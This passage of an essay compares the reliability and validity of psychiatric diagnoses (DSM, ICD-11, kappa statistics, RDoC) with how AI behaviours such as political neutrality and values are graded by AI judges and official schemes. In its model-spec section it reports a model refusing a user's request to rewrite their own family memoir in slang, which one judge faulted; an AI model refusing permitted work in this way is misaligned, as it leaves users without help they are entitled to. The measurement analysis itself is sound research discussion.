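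### A lower bar or a harder test

Boberg and colleagues set some of these figures beside older ones, from a 1974 review by Robert Spitzer and Joseph Fleiss, a 1977 study by Helzer and colleagues, and the DSM-III trials:

| Diagnosis | Spitzer and Fleiss, 1974 | Helzer and colleagues, 1977 | DSM-III trials, 1980 | DSM-5 trials, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
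| Mood disorders, taken together | 0.41 | – | 0.83 | – |
| Mania or bipolar I | – | 0.82 | – | 0.56 |
| Depression | – | 0.55 | – | 0.28 |
| Anxiety disorders (DSM-5: generalised anxiety) | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

On these numbers, reliability improved greatly with DSM-III and then fell back to its earlier level or lower. Boberg and colleagues add that the standard for a good result has dropped. In the 1970s Spitzer and Fleiss called only kappas above 0.7 satisfactory, whereas the DSM-5 team called 0.40 good. Of the 23 results from 2013, only the 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia, would pass the old standard.

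Regier and colleagues reply that the DSM-5 trials were a more realistic test. The DSM-IV trials had used carefully selected patients and highly trained clinicians, and often both clinicians watched the same videotape. The DSM-5 trials took patients as they came, including those with several conditions or an unclear picture, so the team expected lower figures. The criteria for major depression had not changed since DSM-IV, so new wording cannot explain the 0.28. For generalised anxiety, the team compared the old and new criteria directly and found little difference between them.

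This answer is convincing for DSM-IV but less so for DSM-III. Regier and colleagues themselves report that the DSM-III trials also used representative patients and ordinary interviews, and that two-thirds of the patients had two separate interviews. But the other third had a single interview that two clinicians rated. Many diagnoses had fewer than six patients, so the researchers merged them into broad groups, which are easier to agree on. DSM-III also let a serious diagnosis such as schizophrenia override a lesser one, which left fewer labels to disagree about. These differences probably explain part of the fall from 0.81 to 0.46 for schizophrenia, but nobody can say how much.

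Both sides seem to be right, since the test became harder and the terms used to describe its results became more generous. A harder test explains a low score, but it doesn't make the label more reliable for the patient. If the unchanged criteria for depression scored 0.28 in these clinics, they had probably been about that unreliable in ordinary use the whole time DSM-IV was in force.

Even the 2013 figures may overstate reliability in ordinary practice. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published alongside the results, defends the trials and estimates that two-thirds of patients in a general psychiatric practice would get a reliable main diagnosis at the first visit. But it notes that the trials took place in academic centres, that clinicians working alone may not have the resources for the same training, and that all the patients had to speak and read English.

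Better interviewing would not remove the disagreement. In Boberg and colleagues' study, every doctor read the same text, and 94% recognised a textbook case of bipolar disorder. But for one case written to meet the criteria for schizophrenia, 41% chose obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% chose schizophrenia. Years of experience made no significant difference. The researchers had not told the doctors to work through the ICD-10 criteria one by one, and the doctors might have done better if they had.

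### Two clinicians at one interview

WHO used an easier test for the mental health chapter of the ICD-11. In its main study of adult patients, two clinicians sat in on the same interview and then made their diagnoses separately. The study covered 1,806 patients at 28 centres in 13 countries, and kappas ran from 0.45 for dysthymic disorder, a long-lasting low mood, to 0.88 for social anxiety disorder. *ICD-11 Guidelines for mental and behavioral disorders of children and adolescents* reports that researchers in Mexico City used the same arrangement with 52 young patients, with one psychiatrist interviewing and another observing.

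These kappas look much better than the APA's, but having two clinicians hear the same interview rules out disagreements that arise because one forgot to ask about drinking or because the patient said more in one interview than in another. *Psychometric Properties of the Diagnostic Interview for Sexual Dysfunctions in Women* shows how much this can matter. With the same interview guide, kappa for female sexual interest/arousal disorder was 0.89 when the second rating came from a recording of the first interview and 0.69 when it came from a new interview. That is one diagnosis in a sample of about 100 women, so it doesn't justify subtracting 0.2 from every ICD-11 result.

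WHO's method suits the narrower question of whether clinicians who have the same facts apply the guidelines in the same way. According to *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria*, WHO's 2024 manual describes the reliability of the guidelines as "confirmed" by the field studies. A clinician who doesn't know which question the studies tested could take this as a prediction of how often diagnoses from two separate appointments will match, and would then expect too much agreement.

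### How companies have checked AI labels

Like WHO's clinicians, graders of AI answers nearly always judge the same material, in their case a transcript. This is often fair, because a regulator would also judge a transcript. But the published checks make the task easier in other ways.

Huang and colleagues report that reviewers accepted the labels for the values in Claude's answers 98.8% of the time. The reviewers had already seen those labels, so this figure can't be used to calculate kappa, which requires independent ratings. In the same check, reviewers accepted the list of users' values 93.8% of the time and the label for how Claude had responded to those values 90% of the time. The response label had seven options, and the reviewers found it hard to tell mild support from strong support. Acceptance was lowest when the extractor had to choose one label, as an official test would require.

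Anthropic's test of political even-handedness comes closer to a proper reliability study. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 grading the answers. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also graded a sample of the pairs, and agreed with Sonnet 92% and 94% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time, so Anthropic concludes that the models were substantially more consistent than people.

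Anthropic gives no kappa for the 92% agreement, and kappa depends on how often the graders failed a pair. If they failed 5% of pairs, kappa would be 0.16, as in the earlier example. The six models in the test scored 89.5% on average, which suggests that the graders failed roughly 10.5% of pairs, and kappa would then be about 0.57. That would be a decent result, though the true rate in the sample may have been different. The 85% in the comparison with people could also correspond to a good or a poor kappa, depending on how often the human graders saw bias.

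Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that the check with GPT-5 used 250 prompts, and that the two graders' even-handedness scores differed most for Llama 4, the model that scored worst. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer merely remarked that the issue was complex, or in which one side got a noticeably more persuasive case, whereas Claude failed such pairs. This disagreement matters because a government tester would most need to judge correctly the models with the most apparent bias.

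Raw agreement between raters is uninformative when the behaviour is rare. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. Two graders who each flagged one response in 10,000 at random would agree 99.98% of the time. The APA had a milder version of this problem. For a diagnosis that 5% of patients have, Clarke and colleagues calculated that a precise kappa would require 560 randomly chosen patients, of whom 28 would have the condition. The APA's sites instead sampled extra patients who seemed likely to have the rarer disorders, and the analysts then weighted the results to match the clinic as a whole. Anyone testing an AI system could do the same with much less effort. Collecting 28 biased ChatGPT responses by random sampling would mean reading about 280,000 responses.

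### Three judges and one rulebook

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave AI judges a hard test, checking whether they interpret OpenAI's published model specification the same way. The specification is a long document of rules for how OpenAI's models should behave. The researchers drew random pairs of values from the 3,307 in Anthropic's taxonomy and had language models write requests that set the two against each other. Five OpenAI models answered the requests. Then Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each read the whole specification and judged whether each answer complied.

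Over 5,000 answers, Claude found a problem in 48.1%, Gemini in 36.5% and o3 in 35.5%. Kappa for all three judges together was 0.42. Zhang and colleagues give only raw agreement for each pair of judges, but the kappas follow from the rates at which they flagged answers:

| Judges | Agreement | Kappa (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% | 0.34 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 0.44 |
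| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 0.50 |

The DSM-5 team would have called 0.42 good. Spitzer and Fleiss would not have.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that most of the disagreements came from different readings of the rules and few from carelessness. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. The o3 judge passed the answer because nothing in it was false, but Claude failed it because leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. In another, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini passed the refusal as polite pushback in the user's interest, while Claude failed it on the grounds that users may have their own material rewritten as they like. No judge was always the strictest. Claude passed an explanation of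 how banks assess loans that o3 failed for lacking a financial disclaimer.

The home-school case applies directly to GSA's contract clause, which requires accuracy but leaves unclear whether an omission can break the rule. Written criteria don't guarantee that raters will agree either, as psychiatrists found. Jeong gives operational criteria for AI conditions such as Shell Drift Syndrome, but says his scheme for describing symptoms has had limited clinical testing.

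How a tester combines the judges' verdicts matters at least as much as which judges it picks. Zhang and colleagues looked at the requests on which OpenAI's models differed most from one another. All five models broke the specification on 9.7% of these requests if a majority of judges had to fault an answer, and on 49.4% if one judge was enough. The courts had the same difficulty combining Joseph Smith's five IQ scores, and an agency that uses several graders will need a rule for combining their verdicts before the first dispute.

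The requests were deliberately difficult, so the judges would probably agree more often on ordinary conversations. Kappa might not rise, though, because violations would also be rarer. The judges were models from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer careless mistakes. But even a more capable judge would have to decide for itself whether an omission counts as inaccuracy, because the specification doesn't cover that.

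### What official schemes are likely to report

The medical record suggests that official AI schemes will report high agreement between raters, but will measure it under easier conditions than those in which officials use the labels. The cases might be clear-cut, the second rater might see the first one's answer, or the scheme might report the raw percentage of agreement on a rare fault. This is an inference from medicine, where practice is divided. WHO chose the easier design for the ICD-11, while the APA moved to a harder one for DSM-5 and published the embarrassing results.

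The AI evidence so far comes from researchers and companies, and most of it fits the pattern. The reviewers of Claude's values saw the extractor's labels first, and the two raters who reached a kappa of 0.70 on the *Psychopathia Machinalis* cases chose from only three options. Anthropic's 92% comes from single replies to short prompts, mostly about American politics, while people who use chatbots at work have long conversations. Zhang and colleagues are the exception. They reported low agreement, but they were looking for faults in a rulebook, so it was a useful finding for them. The same result would make it harder for an agency to defend its decision to suspend a supplier.

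The prediction would be false if GSA, the Chinese standards committee or the European Commission published kappas from raters who had worked separately on the kind of output the scheme judges. Cost is not a major obstacle. The APA paid its clinicians $100 for each interview with an adult and needed most of a year, but an agency could have several models grade thousands of real transcripts in a day.

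### Graders that make the same mistake

Two AI graders may make the same error even when they read an answer separately, a problem that the APA's design largely avoided. Clarke and colleagues insisted on two separate interviews because a reliability figure is trustworthy only if the raters' errors are independent. But developers train their models on much of the same text, and a tester normally gives every grader the same instructions. If most of that text uses one side's terms for abortion or immigration as if they were neutral, all the graders may pass answers that use them.

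Suppose 100 answers out of 1,000 are slanted, and each of two graders catches 60 of them and raises no false alarms. If both miss the same 40, they agree on every answer and kappa is a perfect 1. If their misses are independent, both catch 36, only one of them catches another 48, and both miss 16. They then agree on 95.2% of the answers, and kappa falls to 0.57. The second pair looks much less reliable, but each grader is just as accurate, and the pair is far more useful. Together they find 84 of the slanted answers instead of 60, and a human reviewer can check the answers they disagree on.

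How often this happens with real graders is unknown, and the mechanism is inferred from how developers build them. Anthropic's figures are consistent with it. Sonnet's scores for the tested models correlated almost perfectly with those of Opus, another Claude model (above 0.99 for even-handedness), and less closely with GPT-5's (0.86). But the difference could also come from the grading method. Sonnet graded by the probabilities it assigned to possible verdicts and GPT-5 by the verdict it wrote out, so Anthropic could not give the two exactly the same pass mark. Having Claude label its own answers carries a related risk, though Huang and colleagues add that Claude may be better placed to understand the principles behind them.

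Psychiatrists have shared errors too. If most psychiatrists in New York around 1970 had the same broad idea of schizophrenia, a study confined to the city's hospitals could have found good agreement and missed the problem. A comparison with London revealed it. The equivalent for AI is to use graders from different developers, which helps only as far as their training differs, or to compare the graders' labels with those of people who label the same answers without seeing the graders' labels.

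A tester can also write the cases, which no psychiatrist can do with patients. The tester could take balanced answers, slant some of them by a known amount, and count how many of the slanted ones each grader misses and how many all the graders miss. Somebody would still have to decide what a balanced answer looks like, and on abortion or immigration that person's politics could influence the answer key.

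## Whether an agreed label names anything real

Two nurses with thermometers will nearly always agree on whether a patient has a fever. The label is reliable, and it is useful because a fever is a sign that something is wrong. But fever is not itself a disease. Many different organisms cause infections with the same sweating, headache and rash. A malaria drug does nothing for influenza, so a trial of it on "fever patients" would cure some and not others, however carefully the nurses had read their thermometers.

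Psychiatrists have argued for more than 50 years about how many of their diagnoses are like fever, which doctors can identify reliably but which has many different causes. AI researchers have begun to ask the same about labels such as honesty and neutrality.

### Five tests and a gap

*Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness* (Robins and Guze, 1970) proposed five kinds of evidence that a diagnosis is valid: a clinical description, laboratory studies, criteria that exclude other disorders, follow-up of the patients, and studies of their relatives. When Robins and Guze applied the method to schizophrenia, follow-up and family studies separated patients with a poor outlook from those with a good one. They concluded that the second group had a different illness, not a mild form of the same one. DSM-III later gave many such patients a separate diagnosis, schizophreniform disorder.

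Kendell and Jablensky (2003) pointed out in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses* that Robins and Guze's method assumes disorders are separate things and tests only which ones are real. Robins and Guze took a higher rate of a disorder among patients' relatives as strong evidence of a valid entity, but tallness also runs in families, even though no gap separates tall people from everyone else.

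Kendell and Jablensky therefore set a stricter standard. A diagnosis defined by symptoms is valid only if few people fall between it and similar disorders, or between it and normality, a gap they call a zone of rarity. A diagnosis defined by something deeper, such as the extra chromosome in Down's syndrome, is valid if that feature clearly differs from those of similar conditions. By this standard, most psychiatric diagnoses, including schizophrenia, could not yet count as valid. Most attempts to find zones of rarity had failed, though for most disorders nobody had done the right studies.

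They did not want psychiatrists to give up these diagnoses. In their terms, a diagnosis has utility if it gives a clinician substantial information about how the illness will develop or which treatments will work, or if it suggests testable ideas about causes. They treat validity as all or nothing, but utility as a matter of degree that depends on the user. A diagnosis of schizophrenia, they write, may be invaluable to a psychiatrist but of little use to a criminal lawyer.

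Requiring a natural gap may be too strict a standard for validity. No such gap separates high blood pressure from normal either, as Kendell and Jablensky acknowledge, and doctors don't usually conclude that high blood pressure is unreal. Robert Spitzer, who led the work on DSM-III, used a looser standard, by which a diagnosis is valid to the extent that it provides information beyond its own definition. This standard suits AI better, because a buyer would want to know whether a model that scores well for honesty in a test will also be honest in actual use, and nobody expects a natural gap between honest and dishonest models.

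### When a name becomes a thing

Steven Hyman, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, argues in *The diagnosis of mental disorders* (2010) that psychiatry pursued reliability too early. DSM-III supplied testable definitions when the science of mental disorders was, in his word, "embryonic" and could not yield valid ones. The result was reification, which means treating a provisional category as a thing that exists. *ADHD and reification* explains that Hyman partly blames language, and quotes John Stuart Mill on the tendency to believe that "whatever received a name must be an entity or thing". For example, a teacher might ask why a boy can't sit still, and a doctor might reply that he has attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). If the doctor made the diagnosis because the boy couldn't sit still, the reply doesn't explain his behavior, though it sounds as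 if it does.

Printed warnings don't seem to do much to stop readers from treating a manual's categories as real entities. DSM-IV told readers not to assume that each category was a completely separate entity. Kendell and Jablensky thought readers would assume it anyway, because the manual gave each category an official place and a precise definition. The same could happen with manuals of machine disorders. Jeong's Clarification Aversion Syndrome is so far a name for one agent's failure to ask questions, and an engineer can't tell from the name why the agent failed to ask them.

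Thomas Insel, a later NIMH director, acted on the criticism in spring 2013, just before DSM-5 came out, by announcing that the institute would steer its research away from DSM categories. The Scientist's *NIMH to Steer Away from New Manual* quotes him calling the DSM "at best, a dictionary" and objecting that it rested on no objective laboratory measure. In a passage reprinted in Scientific American's *Psychiatry in Crisis!*, he compared the DSM to a diagnostic system based on "the nature of chest pain or the quality of fever".

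NIMH's alternative, the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), starts from functions such as fear, reward and memory, and encourages researchers to study each at several levels, from genes and brain circuits to behaviour. Researchers can recruit people with different diagnoses, or none, and look for differences that cut across DSM categories.

RDoC has given researchers a way to win grants for such work, but clinicians still can't use it to diagnose patients. In a 2013 headline, Scientific American complained that Insel had rejected the psychiatric "Bible" and replaced it with nothing, which is still roughly true for a patient in a clinic. Even Insel did not want doctors to drop the DSM. Within weeks, he and the APA jointly described it and the ICD as the best information available for clinical diagnosis.

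### The complaint about the next DSM

Ghaemi and Ruffalo, who teach psychiatry at Harvard and the University of Central Florida, think the APA is about to repeat the mistake in the next edition of the DSM. In *Future DSM Plans Overlook Core Problem of Validity* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), they argue that the planned attention to biomarkers, social context and daily functioning won't help if the diagnoses themselves are wrong. By their count, researchers had identified 14 valid diagnoses in the 1970s and DSM-III then listed 292, so they consider the other 278, or 95%, invalid.

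That conclusion doesn't follow, because an unvalidated diagnosis may still turn out to be sound. Ghaemi and Ruffalo's historical point is stronger. DSM-III's leaders admitted that most of the diagnoses lacked validation and argued that reliable definitions would let later research improve them. But according to Ghaemi and Ruffalo, the leaders of DSM-IV and DSM-5 refused to make major changes.

Ruffalo would rank diagnoses by the strength of their evidence. Ghaemi would start again with research criteria based on symptoms, genetics, course of illness and biological markers. They also suggest abolishing the DSM and billing by ICD code alone. That would change less than it appears to, because the ICD's psychiatric criteria were revised to match DSM-III long ago.

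The usual defence is that clinicians have patients to treat in the meantime. *Clinical Utility as a Criterion for Revising Psychiatric Diagnoses* quotes the 2000 text revision of DSM-IV, whose "highest priority" was to provide a helpful guide to clinical practice. Kendell and Jablensky have doubts about the categories' validity but say most clinicians would struggle without them. A psychiatrist who diagnoses bipolar disorder can look up how often such patients relapse and which drugs have worked in trials. Ghaemi and Ruffalo answer that a false dictionary is worse than useless because it misleads.

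The defenders have the better case in the clinic, because a doctor can check whether a diagnosis helps to choose a treatment. Their defence is much weaker when someone uses the label for another purpose. A court or a purchasing office can't rely on the label's usefulness to doctors or researchers, and has to show that it helps with the decision being made.

### Rewording the question

Some of Robins and Guze's tests have fairly direct counterparts for AI. A tester can reword a question and see whether the answer stays the same, compare a model's stated values with its choices, and check whether a score predicts behaviour in a new setting.

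Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models two tests of the same ten values, including security, power and benevolence. The first was a standard human questionnaire, in which respondents rate how well each of 40 short portraits of people fits them. The second used 3,000 real dilemmas from Reddit. For each dilemma, the team wrote questions with four possible actions, each expressing a different value. Across five wordings of the instructions, questionnaire scores varied by 9.3% of their average, and choices in the dilemmas varied by 2.5%.

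So models can give quite stable answers, at least when they choose from a fixed set. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) goes further and reports a "crystallized value core" in advanced models, based on about 150,000 queries.

A model's answers may be consistent only because the questions make it obvious which trait they measure. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) rewrote questionnaire items to make the trait each one measured less obvious. The models' answers to items about the same trait then became less consistent. A model that has learned that kindness is good can approve of kindness whenever a question mentions it, even if it doesn't act kindly when the word is absent.

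The labels may also fail Robins and Guze's third test, which is whether they differ from one another. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports on 45 human questionnaires given to 50 models. A single component accounted for 47.1% of the differences between models. If the questionnaires measured many unrelated traits, one component should not explain nearly half of the variation. Perhaps models differ mainly in how strongly they tend toward the respectable answer, and the questionnaires measure that tendency under dozens of names.

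### What models say and what they choose

In Huang, Qin and colleagues' study, the values that models endorsed in the questionnaire correlated only weakly with those they chose in the dilemmas, at 0.32 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Among 47 American volunteers who took both tests, the correlation was 0.41. Since people show a similar gap, it doesn't prove that models lack values unless we also conclude that most people lack them.

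In the same study, the ten models, five American and five Chinese, made almost identical choices overall, with correlations of 0.99 or higher between every pair. A value label that applies equally to every model can't help a government choose between them.

Recognising that an action expresses a value is also different from preferring that action, as *STONIC* (2026) points out about tests of value recognition. When Huang, Qin and colleagues told four models to pick the action that best matched a named value, the models succeeded 88.7% of the time on average. This shows that the models understand the labels, but not that they act on them unprompted.

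How closely a model's stated values match its choices depends heavily on which answers the tester permits. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models. They made one ranking from abstract questions about which of two values matters more, and another from choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, its two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could also answer "depends" or "equal" to the abstract questions, and the team excluded those answers from the ranking, the correlation rose to about 0.7. When models could give these answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they seldom picked a side.

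There is a reasonable case for the middle design, since a model at work usually has to do something, and its firm opinions are the fairest ones to hold it to. But that design excludes at least 48% of every model's abstract answers, and nearly all of them for some models. A supplier and a rival could truthfully report opposite findings on whether the same model acts on its stated values.

### From the questionnaire to the conversation

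For a buyer, the most important test of a score is whether it predicts what the model will do for users. Song and colleagues tested this on eight models with downloadable weights. The models' answers to two questionnaires gave similar rankings of ten values, with an average correlation of 0.74. The team then calculated how likely each model was to write five plausible replies to each of 104 real requests for help or advice. An earlier study had linked those replies to values with the help of 681 people, so the team could rank the values by how much each model's replies would favour them. These rankings correlated with those from the questionnaires at only 0.31 and 0.28.

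The correlation varied widely around the average. For one questionnaire, it was 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B and slightly negative for Qwen 3 30B, so a tester can't apply one correction to every model. People's questionnaire answers did help predict which replies they found closest to their own thinking, so a questionnaire that is valid for people may not be valid for models. The study's main limitation is that it scored replies written in advance, and models might respond differently when writing freely.

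Official schemes increasingly cover agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) reports that four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, prioritised different values when choosing from a list of behaviours than when acting as agents in the same situations. An agency that tests a model as a chatbot and then deploys it as an agent would be relying on a score from the wrong setting.

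In Jeong's own results, the strength of a disorder varied widely with the task. He tested five games for what he calls Shell-Induced Behavioral Override, the case of the cooperative model that was told to compete. On his index of how strongly instructions override a model's default behaviour, the effect was 0.75 in the trust game, 0.65 in poker, 0.58 in the deception game Avalon, 0.35 in the word game Codenames and 0.10 in chess. Jeong thinks the effect differs because of features of the games, such as the number of available moves. If so, the diagnosis is informative only together with the task, much as an allergy diagnosis is informative only if the doctor knows what the patient is allergic to.

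### How test builders check their own work

Most builders of AI tests have not closely checked whether their tests measure what they are named for. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks included a definition of what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, and the reviewers single out tests of alignment, with "harmlessness" as an example. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks came with any evidence that they measured their subject, and 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

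The review covers papers up to 2024, and practice may have improved since. The reviewers also had some trouble agreeing, with a version of kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, averaging 0.52 on 46 papers that two of them read. But the weakness seems to extend to research on values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never defined values, relying instead on people's preferences, often between two options.

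### What neutrality tests measure

Ideological neutrality, one of the two conditions in Vought's memo, is a good category for these tests because researchers have measured it in several ways, each based on a view of what neutrality is. Anthropic's paired requests treat it as equal help for both sides, which makes more sense for campaign speeches than for topics where the evidence favours one side. *NewsBench* (2026), which covers only American politics, uses rules that experts based on norms from journalism, government and political institutions, so it assumes that those norms are the right ones.

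*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of two online encyclopedias, acknowledges that neutrality "admits many interpretations" and gives its AI graders an eight-part definition. Under this definition, a neutral article should present significant viewpoints in proportion and avoid exaggerating fringe ones. To apply those rules, a grader must already have an opinion about which views are fringe.

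Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, let the public judge which reply to a question about, say, gun control is neutral. They first discard any reply if another possible reply would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. Of the replies that remain, the neutral one has the smallest difference |s₁ − s₂|, where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' average approval scores.

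The team chose 20 divisive American issues, took 200 questions from Reddit posts, and generated eight replies to each. Then 7,434 people stated their own positions and rated four replies each, without knowing which model had written them. The table shows approval on a scale from 0 to 1 and how often a reply passed the first step.

| Reply | Conservative side | Liberal side | Difference | Issues on which it survived |
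|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.12 | 75% |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | −0.07 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | −0.06 | 65% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | −0.01 | 5% |
| GPT-5.4, told to give a paragraph to each side | 0.68 | 0.69 | −0.01 | 85% |

Among the defaults, Grok is the most neutral by the difference between the sides but the worst by the other measure, because on nearly every issue some other reply pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. GPT is the least neutral by the first measure and the best by the second. The two-paragraph reply does well on both, which is encouraging because people who disagreed about an issue could often approve of the same answer.

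Both sides could approve of a comforting falsehood, and the memo requires truth as well as neutrality. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose disputes about values rather than facts. They expect the need to satisfy opponents to discourage false claims, but they have not tested this. Balance can also lower approval. On abortion, conservative approval was 26% lower for the two-paragraph reply than for one that took their side. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to disapproval of including the other side at all.

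Neutrality scores do badly on stability. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each combination, a model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten under a neutral instruction. A statistical classifier then placed the neutral passages on a scale between the model's passages for and against. This method doesn't need an outside definition of the political centre, but it treats the model's versions of the two sides as the ends of the scale, whether or not real supporters and opponents would recognise them.

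Passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic, accounted for 88% of the variation in where the neutral passages fell, though their prompts differed only in genre, emphasis and wording. Language and its interactions explained 62% of the remaining variation. Everything to do with the model explained 12% of it, or less than 2% of the total. Replacing "about" with a near-synonym such as "regarding" moved the neutral point by 0.163 on the team's scale, while changing the model moved it by 0.085.

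Averaging over many prompts removes much of this noise. Two halves of the prompt set gave nearly the same overall pattern across languages and topics (a correlation of 0.93). But for a single model on one topic in one language, the correlation was only about 0.4. An agency that wants to know whether a particular chatbot is neutral on immigration in English would need far more than ten prompts.

Amayuelas and colleagues also ran a version of Anthropic's paired test. Three AI graders judged the same pairs, and the share each called even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. Nobody checked these graders against human judgments. But all three found the most problems on gender, immigration and climate change, so the ranking of topics seems more trustworthy than the percentages.

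The best sign that neutrality names something real is that two of the measures partly agree. The more a model's neutral point moved between languages, the less even-handed the model tended to be (correlation −0.65). With only 11 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.90 to −0.08. Both measures also used the same passages for and against each position, so they are not fully independent.

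There is little evidence that neutrality scores carry over to new settings. Stray and colleagues found that approval fell when users' questions were politically charged, so a test made of calm questions would score a model too highly. Neither they nor Amayuelas and colleagues tested whether a score predicts how a model will handle the work agencies buy it for, such as summarising public comments on a proposed rule.

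A neutrality test could still have utility in Kendell and Jablensky's sense. Amayuelas and colleagues counted 2.86 times as many refusals to argue against a position as refusals to argue for it, mostly from three models. An agency could ask suppliers to correct this imbalance without first settling what neutrality is. It would be less justified in suspending a supplier over a score of 86% when another grader might have given the same answers 97%.

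### Whether research will follow the official labels

Kendell and Jablensky write that after DSM-III, funders and journal editors pressed researchers to define their subjects by the official criteria. Explicit definitions let other people repeat a study, but a study that admits only patients who meet the DSM's definition can't easily show that a different definition would have worked better. Critics of attenuated psychosis syndrome, a label proposed for DSM-5 that covers people thought to be at risk of psychosis, worried about the same thing. *Values and DSM-5* lists preferential funding for research that uses an official category as one way reification can hold back science.

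If AI follows psychiatry, money and research will move towards the official categories before anyone has shown that those categories are valid. Psychiatric researchers felt this pressure because they needed NIMH grants, whereas AI companies, which do much of the research in their field, would feel it because they want government contracts. Academics depend less on any one funder's definitions and can test a new grouping of behaviours on public models within weeks, so the effect should be stronger in company testing than in universities.

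The early evidence fits, with two complications. Stray and colleagues write that AI companies reacted to the White House's neutrality mandate by tuning their models against various neutrality tests, and complain that those tests leave their key terms undefined and that the results aren't checked with people. But researchers were publishing on the political leanings of chatbots by 2023, well before the mandate, so some of the growth would have happened anyway. Stray and colleagues' own study, which used thousands of human raters, also appeared only ten months after the mandate, so validation may arrive much sooner than it did in psychiatry.

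Officials may not be the ones who ask for evidence that an agreed label names anything real. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that no formal or shared method exists for measuring whether AI standards achieve their stated goals of promoting innovation and trust.

A fair check would compare neutrality with a behaviour that the American rules don't name, such as flattery. The prediction is wrong if grants, papers and company tests on neutrality grow no faster than those on flattery between July 2025 and the end of 2028. It is also wrong if most of the growth in neutrality work comes after someone has shown that neutrality scores predict how models behave in real government work.

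## Categories, scales and pass marks

A score of 86% for even-handedness has no consequences until someone decides which scores pass. Florida made such a decision when it barred prisoners with IQ scores above 70 from arguing that they were intellectually disabled. IQ is a dimension, a scale on which everyone has a position, and Florida turned it into a category, which a person is either in or out of. The DSM does the same with most mental disorders, and the Chinese authorities now do it with chatbots.

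Converting a score into a category always loses information. If the cutoff falls between 70 and 71, prisoners with those two scores get different treatment, although the test isn't precise enough to tell them apart, while prisoners who score 50 and 70 get the same treatment, although they differ a great deal.

### 227 ways to qualify for one diagnosis

The DSM-5 lists nine symptoms of major depression: low mood, loss of interest or pleasure, a change in appetite or weight, a change in sleep, restlessness or slowed movement, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, trouble concentrating or deciding, and recurrent thoughts of death. A diagnosis requires at least five, including low mood or loss of interest or pleasure.

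There are 126 ways to choose five symptoms from nine, 84 ways to choose six, 36 to choose seven, 9 to choose eight and 1 to choose all nine, for a total of 256. Of these combinations, 29 include neither core symptom (21 sets of five, 7 of six and 1 of seven), which leaves 227 that qualify. *The definition and measurement of heterogeneity* (Nunes, Trappenberg and Alda, 2020) gives the same total.

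Suppose one patient has low mood, poor appetite, insomnia, restlessness and fatigue. Another has lost interest in everything, sleeps all day, feels guilty, can't concentrate and thinks about death. Both have major depression, though the only symptom they share is a change in sleep, in opposite directions. A third patient has all of the first patient's symptoms except poor appetite, but four symptoms are too few for the diagnosis.

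Counting opposites such as insomnia and oversleeping separately raises the number of qualifying symptom combinations to as many as 10,377, according to *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers* (Lorenzo-Luaces, Buss and Fried, 2021). Two patients can then have no symptom in common.

These counts include every possible combination of symptoms, however rare. Patients do vary, though less than the counts suggest. One study of 1,566 outpatients found 170 of the 227 combinations. In another dataset that Nunes and colleagues cite, two depressed people picked at random had different combinations 96% of the time, the same figure that about 25 equally common combinations would produce.

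The requirement of five symptoms has little science behind it. Robert Spitzer said he chose five because "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much", as the psychiatrist Awais Aftab recalls in Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026). Aftab contrasts this with the threshold for high blood pressure, which doctors set to manage the risk of heart disease. He doesn't object to a best guess as long as it is labeled as one in the manual.

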